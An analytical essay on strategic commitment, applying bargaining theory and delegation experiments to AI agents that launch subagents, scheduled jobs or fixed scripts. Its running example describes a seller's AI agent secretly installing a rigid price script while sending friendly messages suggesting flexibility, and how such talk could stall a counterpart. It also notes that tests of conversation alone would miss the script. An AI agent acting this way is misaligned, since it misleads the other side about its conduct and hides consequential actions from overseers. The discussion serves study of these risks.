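# Delegation to subagents and fixed scripts as strategic commitment by AI agents

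## Commitment, delegation and what an AI agent can set running

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone else because the handover changes how rivals behave. A firm's owners may hire a manager known for starting price wars, so that competitors keep their distance. A government may send an envoy whose instructions allow no concessions. The party that hands over the decision is the principal, and whoever or whatever decides in its place is the delegate. (Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", which is confusing now that the word has a second meaning in computing.)

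An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. It can run code, send messages and place orders, and in many current products it can start other programs that keep running without it. An agent can therefore be a delegate, when a person asks it to negotiate, and a principal, when it starts a program to answer offers in its place. The agent may then keep sending friendly, open messages while the program makes no concessions.

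Bargaining theorists call a step of this kind a commitment. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that it can't go back, or can do so only at a substantial loss. A commitment is credible when other parties have good reason to believe that the actor will carry it out.

### Why it can pay to have fewer choices

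The economist Thomas Schelling worked out why anyone would want to be bound. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory (he had not read the book), then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, starts from a puzzle about haggling. Any price between the lowest a seller will take and the highest a buyer will pay benefits both. Each side would accept any price in that range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. These facts don't determine which price they will agree on. To reach a deal, someone has to concede, and people concede when they think the other side will not.

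Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. Schelling's buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for this house. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, or $2,000 more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. The same holds at every price above $16,000. He shows the seller the contract, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has gained an advantage by making every price above $16,000 worse for himself.

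Schelling described several ways the tactic can fail. The seller may already have bound himself to $19,000, in which case there is no sale, or he may refuse out of spite. He may also find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Commitments also differ in strength. In the formal model in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a party's power to commit comes from how much it would lose by conceding.

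### Choosing a delegate for what it will do

Schelling's essay describes two ways a delegate can commit a principal, as the bet does. The principal may give the delegate instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see them. A purchasing officer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in the same position as the buyer with the contract. Or the principal may pick a delegate with interests of its own. An insurance company's threat to go to court over a dented car is more believable than a private motorist's, because the company has a reputation to keep up for the next accident.

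Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) gives a darker example of the second method, the "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". A government may threaten retaliation, yet others may expect it to back down, because once the threat has failed, carrying it out only adds to the damage. The threat becomes believable if the decision rests with a commander whom everyone knows to be eager to retaliate. Schelling concludes that a rational party may do well to choose an irrational delegate.

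He supports this with a small game. Column moves first, playing I or II, and Row responds with i or ii. A third person, the possible delegate, has a stake in the result but can affect it only if Row delegates the response to them.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Response i | Row 5, Column 3, delegate 2 | Row 0, Column 2, delegate 1 |
| Response ii | Row 0, Column 4, delegate 1 | Row 1, Column 5, delegate 0 |

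If Row keeps the decision, Row will answer I with i, getting 5 rather than 0, and II with ii, getting 1 rather than 0. Column can work this out and plays II, which gives Column 5 rather than the 3 from I. Row gets 1. If Row instead hands the response to the delegate, who does better with i whatever Column does, Column gets 3 from I and 2 from II. Column therefore plays I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to fund the delegate's share of 2, Row keeps 3.

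The gain depends on Row being unable to take the decision back. Once Column has played II, Row would prefer to step in and answer ii. If Column expects this, Column will play II, and Row gains nothing by delegating.

### Subagents, scheduled jobs and fixed scripts

An AI agent has three ordinary ways to start something that acts for it. One is a subagent, another AI agent that the parent agent starts with separate instructions. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, each subagent has its own instructions, permissions and working context and returns a result to its parent, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. *Create custom subagents* gives mundane reasons for using one: it keeps long search results out of the main conversation, limits which tools a task can use, and lets a cheaper model do simple tasks.

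A scheduled job is a script or agent run that someone sets to start at a later time, at intervals or on a trigger. Anthropic offers a version that runs a saved prompt on the company's servers, so it continues after the user closes their laptop. Anything it does through the user's linked accounts appears under the user's name. A lighter version, described in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, repeats a prompt at intervals within a session.

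A fixed script is code that applies a set rule without consulting the model that wrote it. People have used such rules in commerce for years. eBay, for example, lets sellers decline low offers automatically.

A subagent is a language model that interprets its instructions, so a persuasive counterpart or an odd case may lead it to depart from them. A script applies its rule as written. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out. By that standard, ten lines of code are a better commitment than a subagent given the same rule in prose, although the subagent is more likely to recognize that the rule was a mistake.

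Suppose a seller will accept any price above $400 for a used machine and a buyer will pay up to $500, leaving a surplus of $100 to divide. Each sends an AI agent to negotiate. Before any offers arrive, the seller's agent writes a short script and connects it to the channel for offers. The script's only rule is to reject any offer that gives the seller less than $60 of the surplus, which means any price below $460. The seller's agent then tells the buyer's agent that it is "happy to keep talking". The buyer's agent offers $450, an even split, and receives a rejection with a courteous note. It then offers $455 and gets the same response.

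The seller's agent wrote a message suggesting that it might still change its position. It also made a tool call, which is a structured request that makes software do something, to install the script. The tool call ensured that the agent would not move, at least on price, so its actions did not match what its message suggested.

### Four questions to ask of any such step

What does the delegation bind? Who can see it? Who can undo it? And did its maker mean it to bind?

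In the example, the script fixes only the response to price offers, so the seller's agent can still change the delivery date or add a warranty. Schelling noticed that a party who can add issues to a negotiation has a way out of its commitment, and that having a way out weakens the commitment.

A commitment is observable when the other side can see and check it before choosing. Merely stating the commitment is not enough. Schelling compares it to a signed cheque, which one can send by post but cannot prove over the telephone. The buyer's agent in the example has seen some messages and two rejections, which could come from a fixed rule, a stubborn negotiator or a seller waiting for a better bid. To know which, it would have to read the script and have some assurance that this script was actually running. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems,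 uses subagents bound to instructions that others can audit as an example of a credible commitment by an AI.

A delegation is revocable if its maker can still cancel or change it in time to matter. Some devices are designed to prevent this. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. Anthropic's scheduled tasks, by contrast, have a switch on the task's page that pauses the schedule. But such controls help only if someone uses them. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard, after the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. They also cite the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer order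 one, with little chance of recall once triggered.

Intention is the hardest of the four to establish. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an intuitive or accidental one. The seller's agent may have installed its rule because it reasoned that rigidity would help it bargain, or because its user had mentioned a minimum price and a script was the quickest way to respect it. The buyer's agent faces the same fixed rule either way, but the difference matters to anyone deciding what, if anything, went wrong with the seller's agent.

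### Promises, conveniences and lies

Three ideas are easy to confuse with commitment in this sense. The first is a promise, which is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can therefore release the person who made it. Schelling's example is the legal "right" of a company to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money. If the seller's agent had promised to hold the machine until Friday, the buyer could have waived that promise. The buyer can't waive the rule about 60, and the tactic would fail if they could.

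Most automation, by contrast, is done to save effort. An eBay seller who sets a floor to avoid reading silly offers is using much the same rule as the agent in the example. There is no commitment as long as the seller can easily lower the floor and would do so for a good enough reason. The rule becomes a commitment once changing it is impossible or difficult, which can happen without anyone planning it, for instance if the seller goes away for a month and nobody else can edit the listing. It is strategic delegation only if the seller arranged this to influence buyers.

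Binding oneself does not have to be aggressive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent programmed in advance. The review's explanation is that delegation worked as a commitment because people could not change course during the game, so their emotional reactions to what others did mattered less.

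Deception is closely related to commitment, but the buyer with the bet deceives nobody, since he wins by showing the seller a true document. The problem arises when someone hides a commitment behind words that suggest the opposite. Even that may not be a lie. The dictionary definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes and criticises, requires a false statement made with the intention to deceive, and "happy to keep talking" may be true, because the agent will talk for as long as the buyer likes. Whether the agent has deceived the buyer is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) notes that philosophers disagree about whether deceiving someone means giving them a false belief or can also mean keeping them from a true one. On the broader view, the seller's agent may have deceived the buyer if it deliberately kept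 quiet about the script.

### What a test of conversation would pick up

Schelling argued that talk is no substitute for moves. A move can change the game because the player who makes it gives something up or limits what they can do next, so it provides evidence that speech cannot. If developers train an AI negotiator only through dialogue, they correct what it says, and it could learn to sound accommodating without learning anything about which scripts to install. Testing only through dialogue has a similar problem, because an examiner who read the seller's messages would find a patient and polite negotiator and would not see the scripts it had installed.

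Scoring a negotiation's outcome as well as its conversation helps, but only partly. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that sets chat-capable models against one another in business-school negotiation cases, has fixed payoffs, so its scores do not depend on tone. But a payoff of 60 does not show whether a model got it by argument or, in a test that allowed scripts, by using one. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which covers calendar scheduling and marketplace haggling on a user's behalf, also grades the process, so its results depend on how much of the process the graders can see.

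*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the example requires. Its models negotiate through tool calls, and its environment, used for both training and testing, separates binding offers from messages. A record like this would show the seller's friendly messages alongside its refusals, but it would reveal the script only if it included the tool call that installed it.

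This may not matter much in practice, because a model that learns to bargain openly in conversation may also do so when it uses tools. That is an empirical question, but no published experiment appears to follow the whole sequence, from the friendly message and the installed rule to the other side's response, so the evidence has to come from cases that share part of it. The best understood of these is decades old and concerns the pay of company managers.

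## Owners who pay managers to compete harder

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, argued that owners who want profit can be wrong to pay managers according to profit when the firm has few rivals. He began with Schelling's line about the military commander and applied it to a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist does better to share the market than to fight, but it would earn most if the newcomer stayed out. Managers known to enjoy a fight can keep the newcomer out, so the firm may earn more if its managers care about something besides profit.

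Two papers then worked out what such contracts would look like: Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. The owners of each firm set their manager's pay as a mix of profit and sales, and everyone sees the contracts. The managers then compete, by choosing either how much to produce or what price to charge. (Vickers rewards units sold and the other two reward revenue, which comes to the same thing when every unit costs the same to make.)

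### Two firms choosing quantities

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus the total quantity they make. Economists call this Cournot competition. If firm 1 makes q1 units and firm 2 makes q2, firm 1's profit is

(100 − q1 − q2 − 40) × q1 = (60 − q1 − q2) × q1.

For a given q2, this is zero when q1 is 0 or 60 − q2, and it peaks halfway between. Firm 1's best response is therefore (60 − q2)/2, so it makes half a unit less for every extra unit its rival makes. Firm 2's best response is likewise (60 − q1)/2, and both firms are at their best response when each makes 20 units. The price is then 60, so each firm earns 20 per unit, for a profit of 400.

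Suppose firm 1's owner now bases part of the manager's pay on revenue. Costs don't reduce revenue, so a manager paid 70% on profit and 30% on revenue counts only 70% of the cost and acts as if each unit cost 28. The owner can therefore set the cost the manager acts on by choosing the weights.

If firm 2 still pays its manager for profit alone, firm 1's owner should have its manager act as if each unit costs 25. Firm 2 responds to q1 by making 30 − q1/2 units, so firm 1's profit is (30 − q1/2) × q1, which peaks at q1 = 30. Firm 2 then makes 15 units and the price is 55, so firm 1 earns 15 × 30 = 450 and firm 2 earns 15 × 15 = 225. A manager who acts as if each unit costs c makes (100 − c − q2)/2 units, which equals 30 when q2 = 15 and c = 25.

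The owner could not get this result by announcing a plan to make 30. If firm 2 believed the announcement and made 15, firm 1 would do better to cut back to 22.5 and earn about 506. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the plan. A manager who acts as if each unit cost 25 would not cut back, because 30 is that manager's best response to 15.

Firm 2's owner can of course do the same. If the two managers act as if their costs were c1 and c2, firm 1 makes (100 − 2c1 + c2)/3 and the price is (100 + c1 + c2)/3. The owner still pays the true cost of 40 per unit, so firm 1's profit is

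(c1 + c2 − 20)/3 × (100 − 2c1 + c2)/3.

This is highest at c1 = 35 − c2/4. When c2 = 40, c1 is 25, as before. When both owners choose this way, each sets a cost of 28. Each manager then makes 24 units, the price falls to 52, and each firm earns 12 × 24 = 288.

The two owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each can either pay for profit alone or use the contract that makes a manager act as if the cost were 28. If the rival pays for profit alone, switching to the second contract raises an owner's profit from 400 to 448. If the rival has already switched, doing the same raises it from 256 to 288. Both owners therefore switch and earn 288 each, although they would earn 400 each if both paid for profit alone. Customers gain because they get 48 units at a price of 52 instead of 40 units at 60. Sklivas describes the result as closer to perfect competition than ordinary Cournot behaviour.

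### Why softer managers pay when firms set prices

The advice reverses if managers choose prices. Suppose the two products differ somewhat, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each firm sells 53 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price, and a unit still costs 40. A firm's most profitable price is then (93 + half the rival's price)/2. If both owners pay their managers for profit alone, each firm charges 62, sells 22 units and earns 484.

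Here, when a rival raises its price, a firm wants to raise its own by a quarter as much. An owner who makes the manager charge 1 more can therefore expect the rival to charge 0.25 more, which wins back some of the customers lost to the higher price. That makes a high price more attractive to the owner than to a manager who takes the rival's price as given. The owner can get the manager to charge more by deducting a little from the manager's pay for every unit sold. When both owners do this, each manager acts as if a unit cost 43, and each firm charges 64, sells 21 units and earns 504.

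| Profits | Both owners pay for profit alone | Only one owner changes the contract | Both change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers choose quantities; the new contract makes them act as if cost were 28 | 400 each | 448 for that firm, 256 for its rival | 288 each |
| Managers choose prices; the new contract makes them act as if cost were 43 | 484 each | 486 for that firm, 502 for its rival | 504 each |

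In both markets, each owner gains by changing the contract, whatever the other owner does. In the quantity market, most of that gain comes at the rival's expense, while in the price market the rival gains more than the owner who made the change. Customers in the price market lose, because they pay 64 instead of 62. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners reward extra sales by more than those sales add to profit when firms choose quantities, and by less when firms choose prices.

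Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, use the terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" for this contrast. Two firms' moves are strategic substitutes if a more aggressive move by one makes the other want to be less aggressive, as when one firm produces more and its rival cuts back. They are strategic complements if a more aggressive move by one makes the other want to be more aggressive, as when one price cut leads to another. The terms describe how rivals respond, not how customers see the products, so the prices in the second example are strategic complements even though customers treat the products as substitutes.

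An owner facing strategic substitutes wants a tougher delegate, because the rival will respond by backing off. With strategic complements, the rival will respond by getting tougher too, so the owner wants a gentler delegate. The used-machine sale, in which a script is fixed to demand $60 of a $100 surplus, is closer to the quantity market, because the more one side is committed to taking, the less the other can ask for and still get a deal. But when both sides commit, the result is worse in the sale than in the quantity market. Two firms with tough managers still earn 288 each, while two sides that each insist on $60 earn nothing.

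### What owners chose in the laboratory

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested the quantity model on 72 students in Berlin, most of them studying business or economics. Each market had two owners and two managers. The price was 60 minus total quantity and there was no production cost, so the model predicts the same quantities and profits as in the example above.

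To keep the game simple, the experimenters gave owners only two contracts to choose from. One was based on profit alone, and the other added a sales bonus of 12 per unit, which has the same effect as lowering the manager's cost from 40 to 28. Managers chose between 16, 20, 24 and 28 units, and everyone had payoff tables. Each session lasted 15 "years". Each year, the owners picked contracts, all four participants learned which ones, and the managers then chose quantities. The bonus contract also included a fixed deduction, so that owners would not choose it just to be generous to their managers.

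The experiment had three versions. In one, the same two firms competed throughout and managers chose quantities four times a year, which gave them time to learn. Another kept the four choices but matched each firm with a new rival every year. Neither produced the expected result, so Huck and colleagues added a third, with a new rival every year and only one quantity choice a year, to give the theory its best chance.

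In theory, owners should always have chosen the bonus. They chose it in 17.8% of cases in the first version, 16.1% in the second and 26.7% in the third. Their choices did not move much closer to the theory with experience. In the second version, no owner chose the bonus in any of the last five years.

The owners may have avoided bonuses as a way of cooperating, since both do better without them. Huck and colleagues think this explains part of the result but doubt that it explains all of it. In an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment they cite, people cooperated about 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% with fixed ones, well below the rate at which these owners avoided the bonus. Cooperation also usually declines as people gain experience, but here it rose in two versions of the experiment. The managers did not collude to keep output low, except to a modest extent when neither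 had a bonus.

Their main explanation is how managers behaved when only one had a bonus. In theory, that manager would make 28 units and the other would cut back to 16. In the version with fixed rivals, they made 24.3 and 23.0 on average. The managers without a bonus were unwilling to cut back that far, and those with one produced less than predicted. The owner who offered the bonus earned about 293, slightly more than the rival's 272 but much less than the predicted 448, and less than the 400 that either could expect if neither offered one. Given how managers behaved, paying for profit alone was the better choice in all three versions, so the owners may have been maximising their own income after all.

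Huck and colleagues suggest that the weaker managers held out, even though it reduced their own earnings, because they disliked earning less than someone else. Other experiments have also found this dislike. Huck and colleagues add that the theory might predict behavior better if the firms had different costs, because the unequal outcome might then be the fairer one.

Later evidence supports the theory better, at least when firms compete on quantity. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, let participants choose from a continuous range of incentives instead of two contracts. Each principal decided how much the delegate should care, positively or negatively, about the other principal's earnings. At a score of 1, the delegate cared only about their own principal's earnings, and at higher scores the delegate also wanted the other principal to earn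 less. With strategic substitutes, the theory predicted a score of 1.4, and principals chose 1.38 on average. Delegates in a weak position again resisted more than they should have, but not enough to make tough incentives a bad choice.

With strategic complements, the theory predicted that principals would choose 0.6, which would have made their delegates friendly. They chose 1.19, which made them slightly hostile. Potters and Yang explain that these delegates cooperated more than their incentives gave them reason to, so the principals had little to gain by encouraging cooperation. The principals earned 44.6 on average, barely more than the 44.4 they would have earned if nobody had delegated and far less than the 67.2 the theory predicted. With strategic substitutes, they earned 64.5, less than the 73.5 they would have earned without delegating.

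The type of contract may matter too, since an owner who ignores one kind of strategic contract might still use another. In *Managerial compensation contracts in quantity-setting duopoly*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners choose between paying managers for a mix of profit and revenue and paying them for performance relative to the rival. Owners chose the relative scheme more often, and managers' output responded to the contracts in the expected direction.

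Outside the laboratory, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) studied a 2006 American rule that made listed companies disclose more about executive pay. Companies with large market shares in Cournot industries responded by adding revenue-based pay for their chief executives. At about the same time, spending on production in these industries rose and margins fell. This doesn't prove that the owners reasoned in the way the models describe, but it is hard to see why disclosure would have prompted the change if the pay was meant only to motivate the executives.

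### From a manager's contract to a subagent's instructions

An AI agent that runs a shop for its user could imitate the owner in these models. It could start a subagent to decide how much stock to sell and instruct it to treat each unit as costing 25 when the true cost is 40. This would raise the user's profit, as it does in the theory, only if several conditions held.

The parent agent must know which kind of market it is in. In the price example, suppose one owner mistakenly hires a tough manager who acts as if the cost were 37. That owner's profit falls from 484 to about 477, and the rival's falls to 467. An agent that had learned from negotiations that firmness works could easily make this mistake in a price market. The parent also needs a rough estimate of demand and of both firms' costs. Fershtman and Judd found that owners should stay closer to paying managers on profit alone when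 they are uncertain about costs at the time they write the contract.

The subagent must also pursue the objective it receives. A manager follows a bonus scheme for the money, whereas a subagent has only its instructions. If it knows the true cost and can tell that its user cares about profit, it may treat the odd instruction as a mistake and make 22.5 units instead of 30, which the contract was supposed to prevent. A script that always makes 30 units would avoid this. But if both firms install that script, each expecting the other to back down, they make 60 units between them, the price falls to 40 and neither earns anything. Two managers who act as if the cost were 25 would adjust to each other, and each would make 25 units and earn 250. The models depend on a delegate who has different aims from the owner but still responds to the rival. A subagent is closer to this than a fixed quantity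 is, provided that it keeps to its aims.

The Berlin experiment departed from the theory in how rivals responded. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game and a game of bidding for a shared resource. Agents told to maximise only their gain in the current round played their best responses and settled at the outcome the theory predicts. With a longer horizon and a prompt that pointed out the benefits of cooperating, they tended to cooperate, and fairness was central to their reasoning. In the equations Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' behaviour, an agent whose rival exceeds the cooperative level puts more weight on matching the rival, until matching becomes too expensive. An agent like that would behave much like the Berlin managers who refused to back down, so a tough subagent would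 gain little against it. The experiment had no delegation stage, so it is only a guess that language models would resist a rival's tough subagent in this way.

As in Schelling's game, the owner must also be unable to reverse the decision. The owners in Huck and colleagues' study could not change a contract until the next year, but a parent agent may be able to rewrite a subagent's instructions in seconds. Hammond and colleagues point out that commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more. The user in the example might therefore gain by giving up the power to stop the subagent, but would then be unable to stop it if it had misjudged the market.

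In all of these models the tough contract is public, so they do not cover a parent agent that uses friendly messages to hide its subagent's instructions.

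## Instructions the other side cannot see

Tough managers raised profits in the quantity market only because the rival firm knew about them and produced less. A secret contract binds a manager as firmly as a public one, but a rival can't respond to a contract it doesn't know about. Likewise, if an AI agent installs a script without telling anyone, the other side can't respond to that commitment.

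### One script, four outcomes

In the used machine example, there is $100 of surplus to divide, and the seller's script rejects any offer that gives the seller less than $60. Suppose the two agents would split the surplus evenly without the script, and the buyer's agent has one last offer to make. It can offer the seller $50, or it can offer $60 and keep $40 for the buyer. The result depends on whether the buyer's agent has seen the script and whether the seller's agent can still remove it.

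| | Seller's agent cannot remove the script | Seller's agent can remove it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent has seen the script | Buyer accepts 40, seller gets 60 | Buyer holds out, seller's agent removes the script, 50 each |
| Buyer's agent has not seen it | Buyer, reassured by friendly messages, holds out for 50, and both get nothing | Buyer holds out, seller's agent removes the script, 50 each |

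The script earns the seller something only if the buyer's agent can see it and the seller's agent can't remove it. If it can be removed, the buyer's agent simply offers an even split and waits, because the seller's agent will prefer $50 to nothing. (This assumes that the seller's agent is paying attention. If the script answers offers overnight while the agent isn't running, the sale may fail even though the agent could have removed the script.)

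Friendly messages hurt the seller when the script is hidden and permanent. If the buyer's agent assigns probability q to facing a fixed script, holding out earns it 50 × (1 − q) on average and conceding earns it 40 for certain, so it should concede when q is above 0.2. A wary agent might have put q at 0.25 and conceded, but reassuring messages lower its estimate and make it more likely to hold out.

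In this sale, a hidden script never helps the seller. If the buyer's agent concedes, the seller's agent gets $60 with or without a script. If the buyer's agent holds out, the seller's agent gets $50 without a script and nothing with a permanent one.

### Why a secret contract does not move a rival

Katz (1991) asked in *Game-Playing Agents* whether contracts that outsiders can't observe can commit anyone. They can't if principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows there is a contract that solves the usual problems of getting a delegate to do the job properly. Under these conditions, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.)

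A rival that cannot see the owner's contract can respond only to the contract it expects. The owner therefore takes the rival's choice as given and writes the contract that does best against it, which makes the delegate do what the owner would have done. In the quantity market, for example, a secret contract for 30 units against a rival making 20 would cut the owner's profit from 400 to 300. By contrast, *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when the contracts are common knowledge, delegation can produce any outcome in which no player could be made better off without hurting another.

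Katz's result leaves room for hidden commitments in games where one side moves after the other. The sale has a Nash equilibrium in which the seller plans to refuse $50 and the buyer, expecting this, offers $60. Without a script, the plan is an empty threat, since the seller would take $50 if offered it. A permanent script makes the threat real, even if nobody has seen it. But an unseen script gives the buyer's agent no reason to expect the threat, and in another equilibrium the buyer's agent correctly expects no script and offers $50.

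Katz also found that secret contracts can commit a delegate when his conditions fail, as he thought they typically would. A principal may include a term only to motivate the delegate or share risk, but the term may also make the delegate a tougher opponent. Rivals who understand why such terms are common can expect them without reading the contract. Similarly, many companies might set a minimum price for their AI sales agents to prevent costly errors. If a buyer's agent knew that more than a fifth of sellers had a fixed minimum that gave them $60, it would do best to concede, even without seeing any seller's script.

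### A first move seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Committing to a script may therefore bring no first-mover advantage, even if the buyer's agent can get a report on the script that is nearly always right.

To see why, suppose that installing the script costs the seller $1, and that the buyer's agent receives a report, correct 99% of the time, on whether the script is there. Suppose also that neither agent randomises and each has correctly predicted the other's plan. If the seller plans to install the script, the buyer's agent is certain that it is there, so it will treat a report to the contrary as an error and offer $60 anyway. The seller could then skip the script, save $1 and still get $60, which means that installing it is not an equilibrium.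 Not installing it is an equilibrium, because the buyer's agent will then treat any report of a script as an error and hold out for $50.

This argument depends on the buyer's agent being certain whether the script is installed before it reads the report. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* disputes Bagwell's conclusion on this ground, showing that his game also has an equilibrium with randomised choices, whose outcome is close to the result under perfect observation when there is little noise. The sale also has such an equilibrium. The seller's agent installs the script about 96% of the time, and because the script is occasionally missing, the buyer's agent has a reason to pay attention to the report. The buyer's agent always offers $60 when the report says the script is installed, and does so about 89% of the time when the report says it isn't. The seller earns about $58.90 on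 average, compared with $59 if the reports were perfect.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for games with more players. Except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise always survives approximately when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's in the laboratory, with signals of different quality, and experienced players' choices did not support Bagwell's prediction. Slight noise is therefore probably a smaller problem than his result suggests.

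The cost of looking may be a more serious problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second mover must pay even a small cost to observe the first move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. A buyer's agent that is sure what it will find has no reason to pay to look, and if it won't look, the seller has no reason to install the script. Here too the result weakens if players sometimes make mistakes, because then the buyer's agent can learn something by looking. But checking an AI agent's script takes work, and a buyer's agent might reasonably decide that a $100 surplus doesn't justify it.

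### When the other side knows only that there is a delegate

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps even though outsiders can't observe it and the players could have played the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely outsiders are to observe the delegation.

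In the sale example, suppose the buyer's agent sees the permanent script with probability p and otherwise assumes there is none. The seller gets $60 if the agent sees the script and nothing if it doesn't, so installing the script beats a certain $50 only if p is above five in six. Repeated sales could help, because a seller who loses the first few may become known for refusing, and later buyers would then concede without seeing the script.

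Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, studied delegation when the other side knows that it faces a delegate but can't see the contract. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers low.

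The responder can instead pay for a delegate, under either a weak contract that rewards accepting every offer or a tough one that rewards rejecting low offers and accepting high ones. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract, and does best to offer high if the chance of a tough contract is more than four in five. In one equilibrium, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would assume that any delegate had the weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok think this assumption is unreasonable. A responder who hires a delegate under the weak contract gets the same low offer as before and also pays the delegate, so the only good reason to hire one is to use the tough contract. A proposer who follows this reasoning will offer high, so delegation works even though the contract is secret.

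A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate might also conclude that the responder made a mistake. Koçkesen and Ok find this less plausible, because hiring someone takes time and effort and people rarely do it by accident. That argument is weaker for AI agents, because a parent agent can start a subagent with little time or effort and often has ordinary reasons to. A buyer's agent that learns only that a subagent is handling offers can infer little about how tough the subagent will be.

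### Contracts that the parties can quietly change

Koçkesen and Ok assumed that the principal and delegate couldn't renegotiate after the game began. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) examines what happens if they can. A contract works as a threat by making someone act against their own interest in the situation it is meant to prevent. If that situation arises anyway, both parties can gain by changing the contract. A rival who expects this will ignore the threat, whether or not the original contract was public.

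In their bargaining example, the responder gets 3 from accepting a high offer, 1 from accepting a low one and 0 from rejecting a low one. Before the game, the responder agrees to pay an outsider a fee after accepting an offer, and 1 less than that fee after rejecting. After a low offer, the responder is left with 1 minus the fee whether it accepts or rejects, so it is willing to reject. But if the outsider can see that the offer was low, the two will prefer to cancel the contract, because together they get 1 more if the responder accepts. The proposer knows this, so it makes a low offer.

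The contract can survive if the outsider sees only whether the responder accepts. Suppose the responder asks to renegotiate after a low offer. The outsider can't tell that the offer was low and may believe it was high. After a high offer, the responder would accept under the old contract and pay the full fee, so the outsider refuses to take less and the contract stands. A proposer who understands this makes a high offer, and the responder gets 3 minus the fee. But Gerratana and Koçkesen give a second example in which the threat fails even though the outsider can't see the first move.

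They also discuss a model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard in which a principal publicly announces a contract and may then secretly change it. The announcement can still have some effect, depending on whether the players' moves are strategic substitutes or complements and whether each side's moves help or hurt the other. An announced contract might matter partly because the delegate has to agree to any change and won't accept a worse deal.

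Showing a script to the buyer's agent proves little if the seller's agent can edit the script without anyone's agreement. The commitment would be stronger if someone else controlled the script and couldn't check what the buyer had offered, because that person would have less reason to trust a request for an exception.

### What friendly words could gain

An agent that has installed a permanent script might still send messages suggesting that it could compromise, to keep the other side negotiating until its alternatives expire. Suppose another seller has a similar machine that would give the buyer $45 of surplus, but only until Friday. If the buyer's agent learns about the script on Thursday, it will buy the other machine, because the script leaves it only $40. If it expects an even split, worth $50, it will keep talking. On Saturday, the seller's agent can show it the script, and the buyer's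 agent will do best to accept $40. The seller gets $60, which is $10 more than it would get from an honest negotiation. Friendly talk could also discourage the buyer's agent from binding itself first. But all of this works only if the seller's agent can prove, before the buyer makes its last offer, that the script exists and can't be changed, and if the buyer doesn't refuse out of anger.

If the seller's agent never reveals the script, the buyer's agent may still infer it from the refusals. Suppose the buyer's agent initially sees a 10% chance of a script, and believes a seller without one would refuse each early offer of an even split half the time. After two refusals, its estimate rises to about 31%, which is enough to make it concede if its next offer is the last. If friendly messages have lowered its initial estimate to 2%, it takes four refusals. The messages therefore delay the concession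 the script is meant to produce, and the seller loses the sale if the buyer runs out of time before conceding.

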